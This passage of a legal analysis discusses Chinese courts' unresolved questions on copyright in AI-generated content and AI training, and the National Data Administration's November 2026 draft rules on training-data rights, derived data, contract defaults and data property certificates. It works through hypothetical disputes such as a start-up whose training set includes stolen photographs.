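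The two questions Li named are whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted and how the law should treat training AI on other people's works without permission. Li said opinions had differed widely during drafting and the court needed to understand the questions better. The SPC would watch how practice developed, draw on its trial experience and try to build a consensus.

Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that the SPC also lacked internal consensus on some issues, including these two, and that the draft went to the adjudication committee without them.

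The drafters also said that no country had yet made a rule on AI output. This is not quite right, since Britain's 1988 copyright act provided for works that a computer generates without a human author. But Parliament wrote that rule decades before prompt-based image generators existed, so it would have given the drafters little help.

The national intellectual property plan for 2026 gives six bodies, including the SPC and the Party's propaganda department, the task of exploring and refining protection rules for AI and big data. The 2025 plan had almost the same wording. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the SPC probably consulted the other five on its draft, and perhaps the legislature's staff. The propaganda department is helping to revise the copyright regulations, so the SPC would have been unwise to announce a rule on AI training that the new regulations might soon contradict.

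The drafters may also have dropped the two hardest questions to meet a deadline. Supreme People's Court Monitor suspects that the SPC timed the release to fit Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda.

Sun defends the omissions, arguing that the SPC made rules where public concern was strong and the legal basis clear, as with face-swapping and price discrimination. On Sun's account, it left other issues until there was more experience to draw on, because rules made too hastily could become rigid. Fang lists the same two omissions first among the Opinions' shortcomings.

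Both have a point, but Sun's argument is stronger for AI pictures than for training. Courts already generally ask what the person contributed to a picture, and a few more judgments could show how much is enough. A careful creator can also keep records, though they may not be enough. A developer can't do much to prepare for the answer on training. It has to decide now whether to pay for licences, and if it guesses wrong, it has either wasted the money or built its model on infringing copies. The uncertainty also hurts illustrators, because developers won't pay much for permission they may not need.

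The SPC could have reduced the uncertainty without answering the whole question. For example, it could have told courts to treat training on pirated copies as infringement, or explained whether a stored dataset counts as a copy even if the trained model doesn't. Opponents of a single rule for all training could have accepted narrow rules like these, and developers would at least have known which data to avoid.

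### Guidance in the meantime

While the two questions remain open, the SPC will provide guidance under Article 22 by adding reference cases to the People's Court Case Database and answering judges' questions through the Court Answers Platform. Li described this case-by-case approach in March, MLex reported.

The SPC could come close to choosing a side without announcing a rule if it made the Medusa appeal a reference case. In that appeal, the court took a narrow view of when training copies a work. Judges across the country could depart from the decision, but they would have to respond to it if a developer relied on it.

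For AI pictures, the SPC could include one case the user won and one the user lost. Li's portrait and Feng's chairs would make a useful pair because a judge could compare the records in the two cases. They would be less useful for deciding whether a long, detailed prompt is enough without later changes.

The SPC also wants higher courts to try some cases that a lower court would normally hear first. People's Court Daily reports that this applies to disputes that involve major interests, could establish a rule or need a uniform application of the law. Most picture cases start in a basic court and end in an intermediate one, so courts in different cities can keep reaching different conclusions. If an intermediate court tried a training dispute first, the appeal would go to the provincial high court, whose ruling would guide every court in the province. The case would be slower and probably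 more expensive than a claim for a few thousand yuan justifies, so iQiyi is a likelier candidate than the owner of the badger.

Answers to judges' questions are quicker but harder for outsiders to follow. A judge in Chengdu might ask a higher court whether a developer's private folder of illustrations infringes copyright, then decide the case based on the reply. Unless the SPC published the reply, a developer in another province would have no way to find out the answer.

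## The data regulator's draft of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI that would help a buyer who later learns that the seller had stolen the data. Article 16 of the SPC's Opinions treats a purchase as a lawful way to acquire data but does not cover this case. The administration gave the public until 6 December to comment, a short time for a text that touches contract, copyright and privacy law.

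In June, five months before the draft, MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reported that the agency planned to refine the rules on training data. In late August its head, Liu Liehong, met seven AI, computing and data companies. Their requests included common data standards and public data infrastructure for AI that controls robots and other machines, according to MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026).

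### Who may train on what

The first of the draft's twelve paragraphs applies the three rights from the Data Twenty to AI. A company with the right to use data may train models on them or feed them to a finished model. A company with the right to operate data may supply them to others for the same purposes. If the navigation company had only a right to use the delivery firm's route records, it could train its own traffic model on them but could not pass them to a university that wanted to train one too.

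Each of these permissions applies only if the company breaks no law or contract and infringes nobody else's rights. A developer that has downloaded illustrations, for example, still has to deal with the illustrators' copyright. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026) advises against assuming that training is exempt.

Lin Tao's *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (2025) proposed lenient rules on what goes into a model, strict rules on its output, and an exemption from intellectual property law. The agency took up the point about output in paragraph 7, which would require AI companies to take reasonable measures against output that infringes privacy, trade secrets or copyright. A company that had taken such measures could cite them to reduce or avoid liability. The agency left out the exemption, which it has no power to grant.

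The draft offers creators little beyond encouragement. Under paragraph 6, the agency would support AI companies that give money, other data or a model in exchange for good data. For creators, it suggests free, high-quality AI tools and an unspecified longer-term way of sharing the benefits. This would probably not satisfy the four illustrators suing over Trik, since they object to a cheap image generator.

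Businesses that use smart machines do better under the draft. Suppose a dairy farm's milking machines record each cow's yield and send the figures to the manufacturer. Under paragraph 2, the farm may get a copy of the data and sell it for AI training, but the manufacturer needs the farm's explicit authorisation to sell it for that purpose. The manufacturer will probably put that authorisation in its sales contract.

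### Derived data

A right to use data does not normally include a right to sell them, but paragraph 3 allows a company to supply "derived data" to others for training. Data become derived data when a company that has a right to use them substantially changes their content, form or structure, and so makes them significantly more valuable. It can do this by applying expert knowledge, modelling the data or extracting key information.

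The navigation company's table of average speeds by street and hour should qualify because it differs completely from a log of couriers' trips, but the same log converted to another file format should not. A company that translates 10,000 customer reviews into Portuguese would be a harder case. Every word changes and the reviews become far more useful to a Brazilian developer, but they still express the same opinions. If the reviews are original enough for copyright, the company would also need the reviewers' permission to translate them.

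The agency promises more detailed guidance on what counts as derived data. The registries that issue data certificates also need this guidance, because they have common principles for reviewing derived data but no settled standards, as People's Daily reported in October. A seller can avoid disputes over the definition by forbidding resale of derived data in the contract, since the permission in paragraph 3 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

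### When the contract is silent

Many companies sold data before anyone involved had thought of using it to train a model. Under paragraph 4, if the contract does not specify a purpose, the buyer may train models on the data and supply it to others for training, as long as doing so breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights.

Suppose a pharmacy chain sold its sales figures to a market research firm in 2019 for a report on cold remedies, under a contract that didn't state what the figures could be used for. The draft would let the research firm sell the figures to an AI company today, but a court might well disagree. Article 510 of the Civil Code requires judges to fill such gaps from the contract's other terms or from trade practice, and a low price might persuade a judge that the parties had only the one report in mind.

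Copyright law has the opposite default, under which a licensee may exercise only the rights that the owner expressly granted. The default in paragraph 4 would therefore be of little help to a buyer of photographs. It matters more for sales figures and machine readings, which are seldom protected by copyright.

It is also unclear how the default fits with paragraph 1. If a contract grants only the right to use data and does not mention purpose, paragraph 1 seems to stop the buyer from supplying the data to others, while paragraph 4, read alone, would allow it.

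Under paragraph 5, a contractor, such as a firm that labels X-rays for a hospital, gets no right to hold, use or operate the original scans, the working files or the results unless a law or the contract provides otherwise. It may train a model on them only with the hospital's explicit authorisation. This seems right, because the hospital handed over the scans to have them labelled and paid for the work.

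It will be hard to decide who is a contractor. An AI company might give the hospital a free diagnostic tool that also stores the hospital's scans, the kind of exchange of a model for data that paragraph 6 encourages. If the contract doesn't mention training, the outcome of a dispute will depend on whether the company is a contractor, as the hospital will argue, or a buyer, as the company will argue.

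### What a certificate would do for a buyer

Paragraph 9 depends on the new national system for registering data property rights. The agency published its trial guide in July to reduce repeated compliance checks and make data cheaper to trade, according to MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026). The agency then chose data exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen as the first registries. The system's first 56 certificates were published in September.

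The certificate in the Datatang case came from the separate register of data intellectual property. That register is much larger. China IPR reports that Zhejiang province alone had issued more than 31,000 certificates by April 2026. Paragraph 9 mentions only data property certificates, so it might not help a buyer who relied on a data intellectual property certificate.

The agency proposes to "explore" treating a certificate as an important factor in deciding whether a buyer took reasonable care and whether it was at fault. The certificate could then reduce or remove the buyer's civil or administrative liability. This is more modest than the presumption of ownership suggested in the Beijing High Court's account of the Datatang case. A buyer could rely on the certificate even if it turned out to be wrong, but the certificate would not make the seller the owner.

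A certificate's value as evidence of care depends on what the registry checked. The agency's April draft of the guide, translated in National Law Review's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026), required a "reasonable and prudent review" of the data's description and source and of the applicant's rights. A registry could ask for more documents and check with other interested parties. It had to refuse data that came from an unlawful source or were under an unresolved ownership dispute. But it would mostly read documents supplied by the applicant, and People's Daily reports that reviewers who understand both data and law are scarce.

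The same April draft let several parties hold the same right to the same data, so a certificate would not assure a buyer that nobody else could sell the dataset.

Sellers want the system to work. Lin Yuchu, whose company Shenyi sells language recordings and texts to AI developers, told People's Daily that without authoritative proof, buyers worry about whether data are lawful and who holds the rights to them. Gu Liang, who runs the Shenzhen exchange, wants courts and lenders to accept the certificates more widely. The exchange issues them, so it has an interest in their acceptance, but the request is reasonable because buyers won't pay much extra for a certificate that judges ignore.

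Buyers may stop checking the data once they have a certificate. A court could reduce this risk by asking what else the buyer knew. A price far below the market rate, or another company's watermark on half the pictures, should worry a careful buyer even if the registry has certified the data.

### A dataset with stolen photographs

Suppose a start-up pays 2 million yuan for 400,000 labelled photographs of sick plants, and the seller shows it a data property certificate. The start-up uses them to train a model that gardeners use to diagnose problems with their roses. Eight months later, it learns that the seller took 60,000 of the photographs from a gardening app, using a program that imitated ordinary users.

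The app's operator has a strong claim against the seller under the data clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Its claim against the start-up, an innocent buyer, is weaker even under existing law. The certificate would strengthen the start-up's defence only until the operator sends the start-up proof of the theft. After that, the start-up can no longer claim to believe the certificate, and the draft does not specify whether it must delete the photographs, retrain the model or pay.

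The gardeners who took the photographs might sue for copyright infringement. A court could order the start-up to delete its copies even if the company had been careful, since fault mainly affects damages, as in the Guangzhou court's Ultraman ruling. The certificate could therefore save the start-up money but would not entitle it to keep the pictures. Whether the training itself infringed copyright remains open.

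The certificate might help most if some photographs show people's faces. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the start-up would have to prove it was not at fault, and a certificate from a registry that had checked for consent would be decent evidence. The people pictured could still demand that the start-up delete the photographs.

The start-up could sue the seller for breach of contract under the Civil Code, with or without the draft. That is probably its best remedy if the seller still has any money.

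The start-up would also want to keep the model. Under the second sentence of paragraph 9, a company that discovers a compliance problem in the data after building a model may still have rights and interests in the model. The company must bear whatever liability the law imposes and not break the law. A court could therefore still order the start-up to delete the model if it found a statutory ground for doing so.

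No Chinese statute deals specifically with this situation. The closest is Article 322 of the Civil Code, which covers making a new thing out of another person's materials. If the parties have no agreement and no other law settles who owns the new thing, a court decides by considering how to make good use of it and how to protect whoever was not at fault. A carpenter who unknowingly builds a table from stolen timber, for example, might keep the table and pay for the wood. A judge could find the comparison useful in a dispute over data, even though data are not physical materials.

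Under that approach, the start-up would have a good case, because 85% of its photographs came from elsewhere and a model that recognises mildew does not reproduce anyone's picture. The Hangzhou court did order Shuimu to delete the Ultraman add-ons, but those were made to reproduce the character. A judge might be less lenient if the seller had stolen all 400,000 photographs. The draft sets no threshold for the share of stolen data.

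The sentence could also help the start-up against a rival that copied its model's parameters, as Yiruike copied Douyin's. The rival would argue that the start-up can't complain about theft when it trained on stolen pictures. A court could accept or reject that argument today, but the draft supports the start-up.

However, the second sentence is weak because it requires neither a certificate nor any care. It covers problems that a company discovers afterwards, so it should not protect a company that knew about them from the start, but it might protect one that never checked. A developer could then train on the data first and pay for it later, and the company behind the gardening app would lose much of its bargaining power.

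It is also hard to reconcile with at least one theory of data property. Wang Nian (2026), in *个人信息权益与数据产权的关系释论*, argues that companies acquire property rights in personal data by processing them lawfully, and that these rights exist alongside those of the people the data concern. On this view, the seller never had any rights in the stolen pictures of people, so the start-up bought none. The draft would still let the start-up have rights in what it made from the pictures.

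### What the agency can ask of a court

Even in its final form, the document would not bind judges. The agency can't require a court to accept a certificate, and it can't excuse a company from liability that a statute imposes. As with the SPC's own Opinions, a judge could at most cite it in the reasoning, after finding it lawful.

The regulator's view can still influence courts. In Guiding Case No. 265, for example, the court relied on government rules to decide what information a learning app needed. "Reasonable care" is just as open to interpretation, and a judge who has never handled a data sale may welcome a regulator's view. The default for contracts that don't address an issue seems less likely to influence courts, because the Civil Code already has a rule for filling such gaps.

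The agency does not control all administrative penalties either, since other authorities also police AI companies. On 6 December, the day comments closed, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau reported that more than 60% of the AI companies police had inspected in 2026 had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the bureau did not give the number inspected. Some of the problems may have been only sloppy labelling, but the figure suggests that many companies could want the protection in paragraph 9.

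The courts could adopt the idea without new legislation. If a buyer relied on a certificate in a lawsuit and won, the SPC could make the judgment a reference case, but that may take years because so few certificates exist. The SPC could move faster by writing a judicial interpretation that treated a certificate as evidence of care under the Civil Code's fault rule.

Only the legislature could realistically create a new property right or a presumption of ownership. The agency's 2026 priorities for the digital economy include advancing a digital economy promotion law, which could contain such a rule. But the agency lists that law under digital governance, separately from its work on data registration.
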